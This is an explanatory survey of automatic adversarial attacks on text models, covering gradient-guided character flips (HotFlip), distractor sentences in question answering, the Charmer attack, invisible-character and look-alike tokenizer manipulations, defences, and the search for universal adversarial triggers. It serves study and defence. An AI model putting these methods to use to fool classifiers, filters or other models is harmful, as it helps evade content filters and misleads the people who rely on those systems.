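# Automatic Generation of Adversarial Text Examples: Gradient-Guided Edits, Universal Triggers and Their Validity

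## What counts as an automatically generated adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input altered or built to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or chosen output. In text, changing one word can be enough. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduces a software library for generating such inputs, describes a film-review classifier that labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. After a program replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier labelled the phrase negative with 100% confidence.

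An attack is a procedure that generates adversarial examples, whatever its purpose. Spammers use attacks to get past filters, researchers use them to find where models break, and *IDT* (2024) builds a privacy-protection method from three of them. An attack is automatic when a program carries out the whole procedure and nobody corrects or selects individual texts.

### From spam filters to neural networks

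Attacks on text are older than the better-known attacks on images. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field to 2004 and object to the common practice of dating it to 2014. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who incurs a penalty for every change to a message. The adversary computes the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that gets the message through, and gives up if that penalty exceeds the gain, since a spammer gains nothing from an email too altered to sell anything.

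That calculation assumed complete knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* and showed how to reverse-engineer simple filters from how they classified test messages. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they measured how many innocent-looking words a spammer has to add. To get half of the blocked spam past either of two filters, a spammer needed 30 words with test messages and up to 150 without them. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam because so much spam already contained them.

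The term "adversarial examples" comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for photographs and handwritten digits that neural networks misclassified after changes too slight for people to notice. Many of these images also misled networks other than the one they were made for, an effect now known as transfer. Researchers still study adversarial images, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

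### How a classifier turns text into numbers

A text classifier first splits its input into tokens, which are characters, words or pieces of words depending on the model. Each token becomes a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. If the vocabulary were *plot, thin, acting, superb, dull*, the vector for "superb" would be (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). Multiplying a token's one-hot vector by a table with one row per token selects that token's row. This row is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the rest of the model's computation. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) attacked a film-review network with a dictionary of 10,000 words and embeddings of 128 numbers.

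The model uses the embeddings to calculate a probability for each label. The loss is a number that is high when the model gives low probability to a specified output. It is commonly the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the correct label has probability 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if it has probability 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input, either to raise the loss for the correct label or to lower it for another label.

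The gradient indicates which changes to the input will raise the loss. For each number in the input, it gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as that number grows. Suppose the embedding of "superb" had only two numbers, (0.90, 0.20), and the gradient there were (−2.0, 0.5). Lowering the first number by 0.01 and raising the second by 0.01 would raise the loss by roughly (−2.0)(−0.01) + (0.5)(0.01) = 0.025. This is approximate because the gradient gives the slope at one point, and the slope may change nearby.

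### Why the image method does not carry over

An attacker can fool an image classifier with very small changes to the pixels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) computed the gradient of the loss for every pixel and moved each pixel by the same tiny amount ε in the direction that raised the loss. They explained that in a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, such a change can shift the output by ε × m × n. In their demonstration on a photograph, ε was 0.007, equivalent to the smallest step in an 8-bit image. If a model had 150,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01, the output would shift by 10.5, although no pixel would visibly change.

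The same step applied to "superb" leads to the point (0.89, 0.21), which is not the embedding of any word. A program can feed this point into the network, but nobody can type it into a review. The smallest real change is to swap in another token, whose embedding may be far away, where the gradient's estimate may be badly wrong. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) also point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, so "too small to see" cannot be the standard for text.

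Papernot and colleagues got around the first obstacle by using the gradient only to choose a direction. Their program replaced a word with the dictionary word that lay closest to that direction, and repeated this until the label changed. It succeeded on all 2,000 training reviews, changing on average about 9 words out of 71, though the network was not strong, with 78% accuracy on unseen reviews. The second obstacle remained, because the altered sentences kept neither their meaning nor their grammar, as Huq and Pervin (2020) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*.

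### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues divide every attack into a goal, a set of permitted edits (which they call a "transformation"), a set of constraints and a search method. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses the same division and treats each attack as a constrained search problem.

In an invented example, a classifier gives the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.91 probability of being positive.

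- The goal is a test on the model's output. Here the program succeeds when the label is no longer "positive".
- The permitted edits determine which changed texts the program may try. This one may replace a word with an entry from a thesaurus.
- The constraints throw out some of those texts. At most one word may change, the new word must be the same part of speech, and function words such as "the" and "but" must stay.
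- The search decides what to try next. The program deletes each of the four remaining words in turn and finds that the probability falls furthest, to 0.52, without "superb". It therefore starts there. "Excellent" gives 0.87, "magnificent" 0.63 and "splendid" 0.41.

At 0.41 the label flips, so the program stops and outputs "The plot is thin but the acting is splendid". The run took eight queries to the model, including the one for the original sentence. Eight of the sixteen published attacks that Morris and colleagues catalogued use some version of this search, which ranks words by importance and then works down the list. The parts are also interchangeable. With a new goal, such as changing every word of a translation, the same edits, constraints and search become an attack on a translation system.

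An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack needs one particular output. The two goals are the same for a classifier with only two labels. But if a classifier sorts news into four topics, an untargeted attack on a world affairs story can succeed with any of the three wrong labels, rather than only with sport. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) uses untargeted attacks because they are generally easier.

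Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. White-box access includes the model's parameters and gradients, while black-box access covers only its outputs, which may be probabilities, as in the invented review, or a bare label. Biggio and Roli caution that the term "black-box" can mislead, because even an attacker with no inside information knows what the system is for and so has a fair idea of what its training data looked like. That may be enough to train a substitute model, attack it with full access and hope that the examples transfer to the target. Otherwise the attacker has to query the target model repeatedly. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* allows its attack 200 queries per text when generating training material and 2,000 when testing a model.

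### Fooling the model and keeping the label

Suppose the program had drawn its replacements from words with similar embeddings instead of from a thesaurus. It might well have picked "dreadful", since words that occur in the same contexts often get similar embeddings. The classifier would have labelled the review negative, and the text would have counted towards the attack success rate, the share of attempted inputs on which an attack reaches its goal. But a review with a thin plot and dreadful acting *is* negative, so the classifier would have been right. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which presents a method that picks edits from gradients, makes the same point about "this was a good movie", where one should expect a different label if "good" is changed to "bad".

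An example is valid only if the original label is still correct for the changed text. Constraints approximate that judgement automatically, and can do so poorly. Even a perfect check on meaning would not guarantee validity. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. Validity is also separate from naturalness, which requires that readers not suspect a program of altering the text. A review full of typing errors can be valid and still look tampered with.

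What the correct label is depends on the task. Five datasets supply most of the tasks in what follows:

- AG News sorts news items into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. Ebrahimi and colleagues give its size as 120,000 training and 7,600 test items.
- SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of sentences from film reviews. Its two-label version, the one that Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, use in their search for token sequences that work on every input, has only "positive" and "negative".
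- SNLI tests inference between two sentences. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,000 pairs. As *Lost in Inference* (2024) explains, workers received an image caption, the premise, and wrote a second sentence, the hypothesis, for each of three labels: entailment (the hypothesis follows), contradiction and neutral.
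- SQuAD contains 107,785 questions about Wikipedia articles. The answer is always a run of words in the accompanying paragraph.
- FEVER is a fact-checking dataset. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, had annotators mark 185,445 claims as Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo on the evidence of Wikipedia. The last label takes some care. The guidelines put "Shakira is Canadian" there even though Wikipedia described her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships.

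### Where automation stops: two attacks on question answering

Jia and Liang (2017) also used SQuAD in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They added a distracting sentence to the end of the paragraph and left the original text, question and answer unchanged, reasoning that most edits to an existing sentence change its meaning. Such an example is valid as long as the new sentence does not contradict the correct answer. They built the sentence in two very different ways.

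AddSent works in four steps. A program first alters the question, swapping nouns and adjectives for antonyms and names and numbers for similar ones, so that "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution. It then looks up a fake answer of the right type, in this case "Central Park". About 50 grammatical rules combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." In the fourth step, five crowdworkers each correct the statement, and three more remove versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the answer. The program tries the remaining versions on the model and keeps the most damaging one.

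AddAny has no such fourth step. It starts from ten random common words and visits their positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 other random common words plus every word of the question, and keeps whichever most lowers the model's expected score. The search stops once the model's top answer shares no words with the correct one. If three passes fail, the program adds four new starting sequences and runs up to three more passes.

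Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100. They also ran a variant of each method. AddOneSent adds a randomly chosen approved sentence without querying the model, and AddCommon is AddAny without the question's words. The averages below cover four models.

| Method | Human work on each example | Access to the model | Mean F1 |
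|---|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | none | none | 76 |
| AddSent | correcting and filtering | answers, a few queries | 31 |
| AddOneSent | correcting and filtering | none | 43 |
| AddAny | none | probabilities, many queries | 7 |
| AddCommon | none | probabilities, many queries | 46 |

Strictly, only the raw drafts of AddSent's sentences are automatically generated, although the abstract describes the sentences themselves that way. People wrote the rules and chose the fake answers in advance, but that is ordinary programming, and the drafts still count as automatic. People then corrected and filtered each sentence, so the drop from 76 to 31 is the result of a procedure that was only partly automatic. AddAny does count as automatic.

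The human work produced good evidence that the examples are valid. Crowdworkers who answered the questions scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 89.2 with AddOneSent. They scored 79.5 with AddSent, but that figure counts the worst of up to five versions, so ordinary mistakes lower it more. Only 27% of the new human errors took their answer from the added sentence, compared with 97% of the models' errors. Jia and Liang also checked 100 AddSent examples that had misled one of the models, and found only one in which a reader could take the added sentence as answering the question.

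They found none in 100 AddAny examples. This is weaker support because they did not test AddAny on outside readers, but it is plausible, since the ten words are gibberish and cannot contradict the paragraph. AddAny's examples are valid but thoroughly unnatural, as no reader would mistake the gibberish for part of a Wikipedia article. They also transferred less well to other models. Words chosen against one model lowered its score to 7.6 but left the other three models' scores between 54 and 61.

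Later models did better than these 2017 models on the same data, though not always because they were more robust. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) attributes the best scores of its BERT models, a newer type of language model, largely to higher accuracy on ordinary questions. Earlier, retraining on AddSent's raw drafts had given only limited protection. It raised one model's score against AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4, but the retrained model scored only 39.2 when Jia and Liang changed the fake answers and moved the added sentence to the front of the paragraph.

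AddAny is fully automatic, but it queries the model for each candidate word. A single question can take thousands of queries, so Jia and Liang ran their tests on a sample of 1,000 questions. The search used the model's probabilities but not its gradients.

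## Choosing character edits from one gradient: HotFlip

HotFlip, the method of Ebrahimi and colleagues, needs far fewer queries than AddAny but requires white-box access. It uses one gradient to estimate how every possible single-character change would affect the loss, and runs the model again only after picking a change. HotFlip mainly targets character-level classifiers, which can process misspelt or unfamiliar words that a word-level model has to treat as unknown.

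One published example is a news item about Soweto township celebrating its hundredth birthday "in a mood of optimism". The classifier gave the correct label, World, a probability of 57%. After a single character flip, from "mood" to "mooP", it gave Science/Technology a probability of 95%.

### A flip as a vector

A character-level model represents each position in the text as a one-hot vector with one entry per character of the alphabet. Replacing character *a* with character *b* changes the entry for *a* from 1 to 0 and the entry for *b* from 0 to 1. This change can be written as a vector *v* covering the whole text, with −1 at *a* and +1 at *b* in the edited position and 0 everywhere else.

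The gradient contains the partial derivative of the loss *J* with respect to each of these entries, including entries for characters that do not occur in the text. For such a character, the derivative is the rate at which the loss would rise if a small amount of the character were added at that position. No real text contains such a mixture, but the network can process it because it only does arithmetic on the numbers.

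Multiplying the gradient entry by entry with *v* and adding up the results estimates the change in the loss. Since *v* has only two entries that are not zero, almost everything drops out:

estimated rise in loss = ∂*J*/∂*x*(*b*) − ∂*J*/∂*x*(*a*)

Suppose that the alphabet had only five characters and that the derivatives at the last letter of "mood" were these invented values:

| | d | n | t | k | P |
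|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 2.1 |
| Estimated rise if it replaces "d" | – | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 1.7 |

The program would choose "P". A probability of 57% corresponds to a loss of 0.56, so the estimated new loss is 2.26 and the estimated new probability of World is about 10%. In practice the program compares all positions at once. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible flips. The program estimates the effect of all of them with one forward pass, which computes the output and the loss, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient.

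### Insertions and deletions as chains of flips

The model that Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked gives every word the same number of positions and fills the unused ones with padding. An insertion shifts the rest of the word one place to the right. Turning "past" into "pas!t" takes two flips: "t" becomes "!", and the padding after it becomes "t". A deletion shifts the rest of the word to the left. Removing the first letter of "ships" takes five flips, because all five positions change, the last one to padding. The estimated rise in loss for the whole edit is the sum of the estimates for its flips.

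An edit near the start of a long word could look more damaging merely because its estimate adds up more terms, so HotFlip divides each estimate by the length of the edit's vector. A chain of *N* flips has 2*N* entries of −1 or +1, so its vector has length √(2*N*), against √2 for a single flip. For example, an insertion that needs three flips and has a total of 2.4 scores 2.4/√6 = 0.98. The flip to "P" has a lower total of 1.7 but a higher score of 1.7/√2 = 1.20.

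The correction may not matter much. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) tried two ways of normalising the same kinds of edit in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* and found that neither had much impact.

### The same score on embeddings

The formula can also use embeddings, which is more convenient for models with large vocabularies. Because a one-hot vector only selects a row of the embedding table, the derivative for entry *b* equals the embedding of *b* multiplied entry by entry with the gradient *g* at that position and summed. Subtracting the same product for *a* gives

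estimated rise in loss = (*e*(*b*) − *e*(*a*)) · *g*

where *e* stands for a token's embedding. Take "superb" again, with embedding (0.90, 0.20) and gradient (−2.0, 0.5), and give "dull" the invented embedding (−0.70, 0.40). The difference between the embeddings is (−1.60, 0.20), and the estimated rise is (−2.0)(−1.60) + (0.5)(0.20) = 3.3. The one-hot route gives 1.6 for "dull" and −1.7 for "superb", and the difference is again 3.3.

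Researchers have since used this form well beyond text classification. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to find substitutions in a model's written reasoning that would make the text less useful for training a copy of the model.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

A flip is a large step, and the estimate assumes that the loss keeps rising at its initial rate from one token to the other. If the loss curves, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance. In the example, the true rise from "superb" to "dull" might be 1.3 rather than the estimated 3.3 because the loss levels off halfway. The program would still choose "dull" over a word with an estimate of 2.0 and no levelling off, even though that word would raise the loss more.

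*GlitchMiner* (2024), a paper on finding tokens that make language models malfunction, attributes the inaccuracy of such estimates to this distance. It also criticises HotFlip for evaluating only one candidate per step, which leaves no chance to catch a bad estimate.

For character models, the estimate is fairly reliable. In their translation work, Ebrahimi and colleagues made the best estimated flip in every word of a German test set and compared the estimated rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both ranked the sentences identically. The estimates also varied less than the true rises, so they are more useful for ranking edits than for predicting how much damage an edit will do. Ebrahimi and colleagues report on a conference poster about HotFlip that the gradient-based search needed one more flip on average to fool the classifier but was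 much faster.

Large vocabularies are harder because, with tens of thousands of candidates, a bad one is more likely to get a high estimate. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a HotFlip-style attack to OpenAI's GPT-2 language model, changing up to 30% of the tokens in Wikipedia passages. The model's average loss per token was 3.92 on the original passages and 8.52 with random replacements. Choosing the candidate with the highest estimate at each position gave a loss of only 8.91. Running the model on the 50 candidates with the highest estimates and choosing by the real loss gave 11.03. The comparison is a little rough because the random replacements used the same positions as the attack with the 50-token shortlist, but most of the increase over random replacement evidently came from checking the shortlist with the real loss.

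Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found the estimates similarly noisy in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. To find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside the model, they sampled replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates. Replacements that helped came almost evenly from throughout that list, although the largest improvements clustered near the top. The estimates also tended to be too low for punctuation and formatting tokens.

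### Searching for several edits

Fooling a classifier usually takes more than one edit. A greedy search makes the best estimated edit, recalculates the gradient on the changed text, and repeats. This can miss the best pair of edits, because the best first edit may not be part of that pair. Suppose edit A has an estimated rise of 1.7 and edit B has 1.5. The best second edit adds 0.4 after A, for a total of 2.1, but 1.1 after B, for a total of 2.6. A greedy search chooses A first, so it ends with 2.1 instead of 2.6.

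Beam search keeps the *b* best partial solutions at each step, so with *b* = 2 it would have kept both A and B and found the better pair. HotFlip scores a sequence of edits by adding up the estimates for each edit, calculated from the gradient of the text just before that edit. In the translation work, Ebrahimi and colleagues improved on this by using the true loss of the text so far and adding an estimate only for the next edit. The forward pass already computes the true loss, so this takes no extra computation, and errors from earlier estimates no longer accumulate.

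With a budget of *r* edits, the search needs about *br* forward passes and as many backward passes. A beam search that scored every candidate exactly would need about *brL*|*V*| queries, where *L* is the number of characters in the text and |*V*| the size of the alphabet. For illustration, take a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam of 10 and a budget of 20 edits:

- HotFlip needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. At 5 milliseconds each, this takes 2 seconds.
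- Exact scoring needs 10 × 20 × 200 × 70 = 2.8 million queries, or almost four hours at the same speed.
- Trying every combination is out of the question. For only two flips there are 19,900 pairs of positions and 4,900 ways to fill each pair, which makes about 97.5 million texts.

The gradient search has a smaller advantage over a black-box attack that makes random edits. On German sentences, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that the gradient search needed 1,900 queries per sentence, compared with 7,800 for random edits, but the running times were comparable because the gradient search also had to run backward passes and sort derivatives.

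### The attack on AG News

The target was a CharCNN-LSTM. It slides filters six characters wide over each word and combines their outputs into one vector per word. A recurrent network then processes these vectors in order and classifies the text into one of the four news topics. The model misclassified 8.27% of the unaltered test items, a strong result at the time.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam width of 10 and limited the attack to changing at most 10% of the characters. They also barred edits that produced a word already in the vocabulary, because these are more likely to change the meaning. This rule doesn't exclude every real word, since one of their published examples changes "ships" to "hips". Still, human readers mostly gave the altered texts their original labels.

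On a tenth of the test set, beam search fooled the classifier more than 90% of the time, even when success required the wrong label to have a confidence of at least 0.9. A black-box attack that tried random character changes did worse, and so did greedy search, especially at high confidence. At a required confidence of 0.5, beam search changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight letters in a 200-character item. Single-letter successes like "mooP" are therefore not typical. About 80% of the edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions two to one.

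To examine why changing a few letters matters so much, Ebrahimi and colleagues took the vector that the network's first stage computes for an edited word and listed the vocabulary words with the closest vectors.

| Edit | Nearest words after the edit |
|---|---|
| local → loral | moral, Moral, coral, morals |
| talk → taln | tall, tale, tales, talent |
| past → pas!t | pasturing, pasture, pastor, Task |
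| lowered → owered | powered, empowered, owed, overpowered |
| actor → actr | act, acting, actress, acts |

A word-level model looks words up in a table and gives every unknown string the same "unknown" vector. An attacker can hide a word from it with a misspelling, but cannot choose what the word turns into. A character-level model computes a new vector for any string. Its space of possible word vectors is therefore much more crowded, and one edit can move a word next to an unrelated one. Changing "local" to "loral", for example, puts the word near "moral" rather than "local". Ebrahimi and colleagues chose edits after which the original word was no longer among the five nearest, so their examples don't show how often this happens. One of these edits, "actr", stays close to words about acting, so it might do the classifier little harm.

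### Training on the attack's own output

HotFlip is fast enough to use for adversarial training, in which a program attacks the current model after each training step and adds the resulting examples, with their original labels, to the training data.

Ebrahimi and colleagues had to simplify the attack to make it fast enough for training. The training version used only flips, because insertions and deletions took much longer to generate. It computed the gradient once and made all the best flips together, up to 20% of the characters, with no search. They compared this with two other kinds of training. One was an earlier method that adds noise to the embeddings and so never produces an actual text. The other used the random character changes of the black-box attack. They then attacked all four models with the full beam search, restricted to flips.

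| Training | Error on unaltered test items | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With noise on the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With HotFlip's flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Real examples chosen by gradient gave the most protection, and randomly chosen ones gave almost none. Error on the ordinary test items fell slightly, by about 47 of 7,600.

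An attack success rate of 69% is still very high. Ebrahimi and colleagues explain it mainly by the fact that the model was trained against a weaker attack than the one used at test time. The training attack chooses all its flips from the gradient of the original text, so it ignores how one flip alters the effect of the next. At test time, the beam search recalculates the gradient after each flip and keeps ten candidates at each step.

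### Replacing whole words

The same formula can rank word replacements, because its derivation holds for any kind of token. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried this on a word-level classifier of film reviews from SST. Each new word had to be the same part of speech as the old one, and the cosine similarity between their embeddings had to be above 0.8 (1 means that both point in the same direction). They did not allow replacing function words or changing a word to another form of itself.

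With one or two word replacements, the attack produced only 41 examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one of them, replacing "good" with "terrific" flipped the label of a review that calls a film "deliberately obtuse and unapproachable", presumably because the stronger praise outweighed everything else. Ebrahimi and colleagues concluded that such examples pose less of a threat to word-level models. However, the 2% figure depends on the constraints as well as the classifier, and looser constraints would have allowed more replacements, valid or not.

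*OutFlip* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2021) reverses the word-level version of HotFlip to train a dialogue system to recognise requests it does not support, without any examples of such requests. The program takes a supported request, finds its most important word, and replaces it with a *dissimilar* word that it estimates will leave the loss low. If the model still gives the old label, the result is probably a request it should have rejected. With a quarter of the request types known in advance, training on these texts gave an F1 score of about 79 on one English dataset, compared with about 70 for the best existing method. On a Korean dataset with three quarters of the types known, it did worse than the existing methods.

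### Character attacks after HotFlip

In their work on translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues changed the loss to concern only one word of the translation, which the attack then tried to remove or replace. For instance, misspelling the German "Psychotherapeut" as "Psy6hothearpeiut" made the system write "psychopath" instead of "therapist". To remove a chosen word from the translation of a German sentence, the gradient search changed 1.9 characters on average, compared with 6.5 for random edits.

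When the aim was to ruin a translation by altering every word, random edits worked almost as well as gradient-guided ones. They lowered the German system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from roughly 32 on clean text to between 4 and 7. The gradient search did only a little better, and it did slightly worse when the edits were swaps of adjacent letters. The gradient helps most when the attacker has a narrow goal or can make only a few edits.

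A more basic limitation is that BERT and most later language models read pieces of words instead of characters, so there is no one-hot entry for a letter and no derivative to compare. An edit can also change the number of tokens. In an example from *TokSuite* (2025), one tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) keeps "doctor" whole but splits the misspelling "doctro" into "doc" and "tro".

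Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, therefore went back to queries. Their attack, Charmer, puts a blank marker between all the characters, so that replacing a marker inserts a letter and replacing a letter with a marker deletes it. It then works in rounds:

1. It places a test character, a space, at each position in turn and notes the loss.
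2. It keeps the 20 positions where this raised the loss most.
3. It tries every character of the alphabet at each of them and makes the single most damaging edit.

For a 200-character text and an alphabet of 70, Charmer would need about 1,800 queries per edit, while greedy HotFlip needs one forward and one backward pass. But Charmer works with any tokenizer. It made a BERT classifier misclassify 98.5% of the AG News items with 3.7 edits on average. A faster version made the 2023 language model Llama 2-Chat 7B misclassify 95.5% of film-review sentences with 2.6 edits.

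Work from 2025 and 2026 has focused on the tokenizer as the weak point. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, compared random character changes with random word deletions at the same rate, and found that the character changes disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much. Deleting a word leaves the other tokens unchanged, while a wrong letter can split a token into several unrelated pieces. *TokSuite* reports that tokenizers with many whole-word tokens tend to be affected most.

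An attacker can exploit this without any search. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that lost 72% of its right answers when an invisible zero-width space followed every character. It lost 57% when all letters with Cyrillic look-alikes were replaced by them, but 5.7% when only a tenth of the letters were replaced. Across 16 such manipulations, the loss of right answers tracked the growth in the number of tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

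### Defences against character edits

An obvious defence is to correct the spelling before the text reaches the classifier. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested two such defences on film reviews: a spelling corrector by Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), and an encoding by Jones and colleagues (2020) that groups similarly spelt words together. In the original tests of both defences, the attacker could edit each word only once, could not change a word's first or last letter or any word under four letters, and could use only lowercase English letters. The table gives Charmer's success rate with all these restrictions, with all but the lowercase rule, and with none.

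| Defence | All restrictions | Lowercase rule lifted | No restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling corrector | 70.34% | 99.22% | 100% |
| Grouped spellings | 0.96% | 98.09% | 100% |

The near-perfect protection in the first column depended on attackers using only lowercase letters. But lifting all the restrictions makes invalid examples more likely, because changing the first letter of a word can easily produce a different word. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing one character turned one word into another, so an image generator drew a different object, which is not really an error.

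Adversarial training has held up better. In the translation work, Ebrahimi and colleagues simplified the attack further, so that training took only three times as long as usual. The German system's score under white-box attack rose from 5.5 to 26.5, with no loss on clean text. But the system still failed on more extreme random noise until the training mix included that noise too.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on Charmer's examples and cut the success of single-character attacks from 64% to 20%. Accuracy on clean reviews fell from 92.4% to 87.2%, and word changes fooled the model as easily as before. Training on word-level attacks did not help against character edits and, if anything, made them slightly more successful.

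A third approach is to try to prove that no attack within a given number of edits can succeed. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) calculate the most that one insertion, deletion or replacement can reduce the winning label's lead over any other label. If the lead is 2.3 and each edit can reduce it by at most 1, no two edits can change the label. The check takes a single forward pass.

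On AG News, the method guaranteed the correct label for 38.8% of items against any one edit and 13.9% against any two. Testing every possible single edit showed that the classifier's label stayed correct on 62% of items, so the method fails to certify many texts that are safe. The classifier is a simple character-level network that labels only 75% of unaltered items correctly, and the method does not yet cover transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's language models. *CERT-ED* (2024) derives a similar guarantee for a classifier that combines its decisions over many copies of the text, each with random deletions.

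Others change how the model reads text. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) presents a model that works directly on bytes, the units in which computers store characters. With 1.3 billion parameters, it scored 39.7% on questions in capital letters, compared with 29.6% for a token-based Llama 3.2 model. Tao and colleagues likewise found that a character-level model stayed robust to character noise, and that training on noisy text improved other models' accuracy under noise by up to 19%.

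These tests used random or uniform changes, while HotFlip looked for the few most damaging ones. A model can cope well with random changes but badly with chosen ones, so these results can be consistent with HotFlip's apparently opposite finding about character-level models. Large language models call for the same caution. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews tests in which GPT-4 came close to human resilience to misspellings, but ordinary misspellings are not edits that a program has chosen to do damage. In experiments by Chan and colleagues, chosen token replacements did more harm than random ones at the same positions in all six models, the newest of which, Qwen2.5, dates from 2024.

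## Finding one token sequence that works on every input

HotFlip runs a new search for every text it attacks, and each search needs the model's gradients. Wallace and colleagues instead use the gradients in a single initial search for a universal trigger, a short token sequence that pushes the model toward a chosen output when added to any text from a dataset. Anyone can then copy the trigger into a new text without access to the model.

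A trigger is "universal" if the same sequence goes into every input, whether or not it succeeds on all of them. Some of the triggers below fail on more than half of the inputs.

### The objective

The attacker first picks a target output, such as the label "negative". The best trigger is the one that gives this output the lowest average loss:

best trigger = the *a* that minimises the average of *L*(*ỹ*, *f*(*a*; *x*)) over all texts *x*

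Here *ỹ* is the target output, *f* is the model, and (*a*; *x*) is the trigger *a* followed by the text *x*. In practice, the program estimates the average on one batch of texts at a time.

Ebrahimi and colleagues' HotFlip attack is untargeted and looks for the largest estimated rise in the loss for the correct label, whereas the trigger search is targeted and looks for the largest estimated fall in the loss for the target.

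A search that lowers the target label's loss and one that raises the correct label's loss weight the texts in a batch differently, even with only two labels, where both push toward the same wrong answer. For example, with the current trigger in front, a model might give two positive reviews probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 of being negative. The slope of the loss for "negative" with respect to the label's log-odds then has size 0.9 for the first review and 0.1 for the second. For the loss of the correct label, the sizes are 0.1 and 0.9. The first search therefore concentrates on reviews the model still classifies correctly, while the second concentrates on those it already misclassifies.

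The average loss is only a stand-in for the number of texts fooled. Suppose that with trigger A, the model gives three positive reviews probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.01 of being negative, and with trigger B it gives all three 0.45. A fools two reviews and B fools none, but A's average loss is 1.54 and B's is 0.80, so a search that minimizes average loss would choose B. Tsymboi, Malaev and colleagues (2023), in *Layerwise universal adversarial attack on NLP models*, instead choose between candidates by the share of predictions that change.

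### One update of the trigger

The attacker has to fix the length of the trigger in advance. Longer triggers work better, and shorter ones attract less notice. The program fills every position with "the" and then repeats these steps:

1. It puts the current trigger in front of every text in a batch, computes the gradient of the target loss at each trigger position, and averages the gradients over the batch.
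2. At each position it scores every token in the vocabulary with HotFlip's linear estimate, (*e*(*b*) − *e*(*a*)) · *g*, and keeps the *k* tokens with the lowest scores.
3. It tries the first position's *k* tokens in the real model and keeps the few triggers with the lowest loss on the batch, as in any beam search.
4. It moves one position to the right, tries that position's *k* tokens in each trigger it has kept, and again keeps the best.
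5. After the last position it takes the best trigger and moves on to a new batch.

The program stops when further batches no longer improve the trigger.

Here is one update with invented numbers. The target label is "negative", the first position holds "the", with embedding (0.1, 0.2), and the batch contains three positive reviews. The gradients at that position are (1.4, −0.2), (0.9, −0.9) and (0.4, −0.7), which average to *g* = (0.9, −0.6). If "zoning" has the embedding (−0.6, 0.9), its difference from "the" is (−0.7, 0.7), and the estimated change in loss is (0.9)(−0.7) + (−0.6)(0.7) = −1.05. The same calculation gives an estimate for every other word, and with *k* = 2, only the two words with the lowest estimates are tested on the real model.

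| Word | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Real average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| the (current) | (0.1, 0.2) | 0 | 2.0 |
| zoning | (−0.6, 0.9) | −1.05 | 1.5 |
| tapping | (−0.9, 0.4) | −1.02 | 1.2 |
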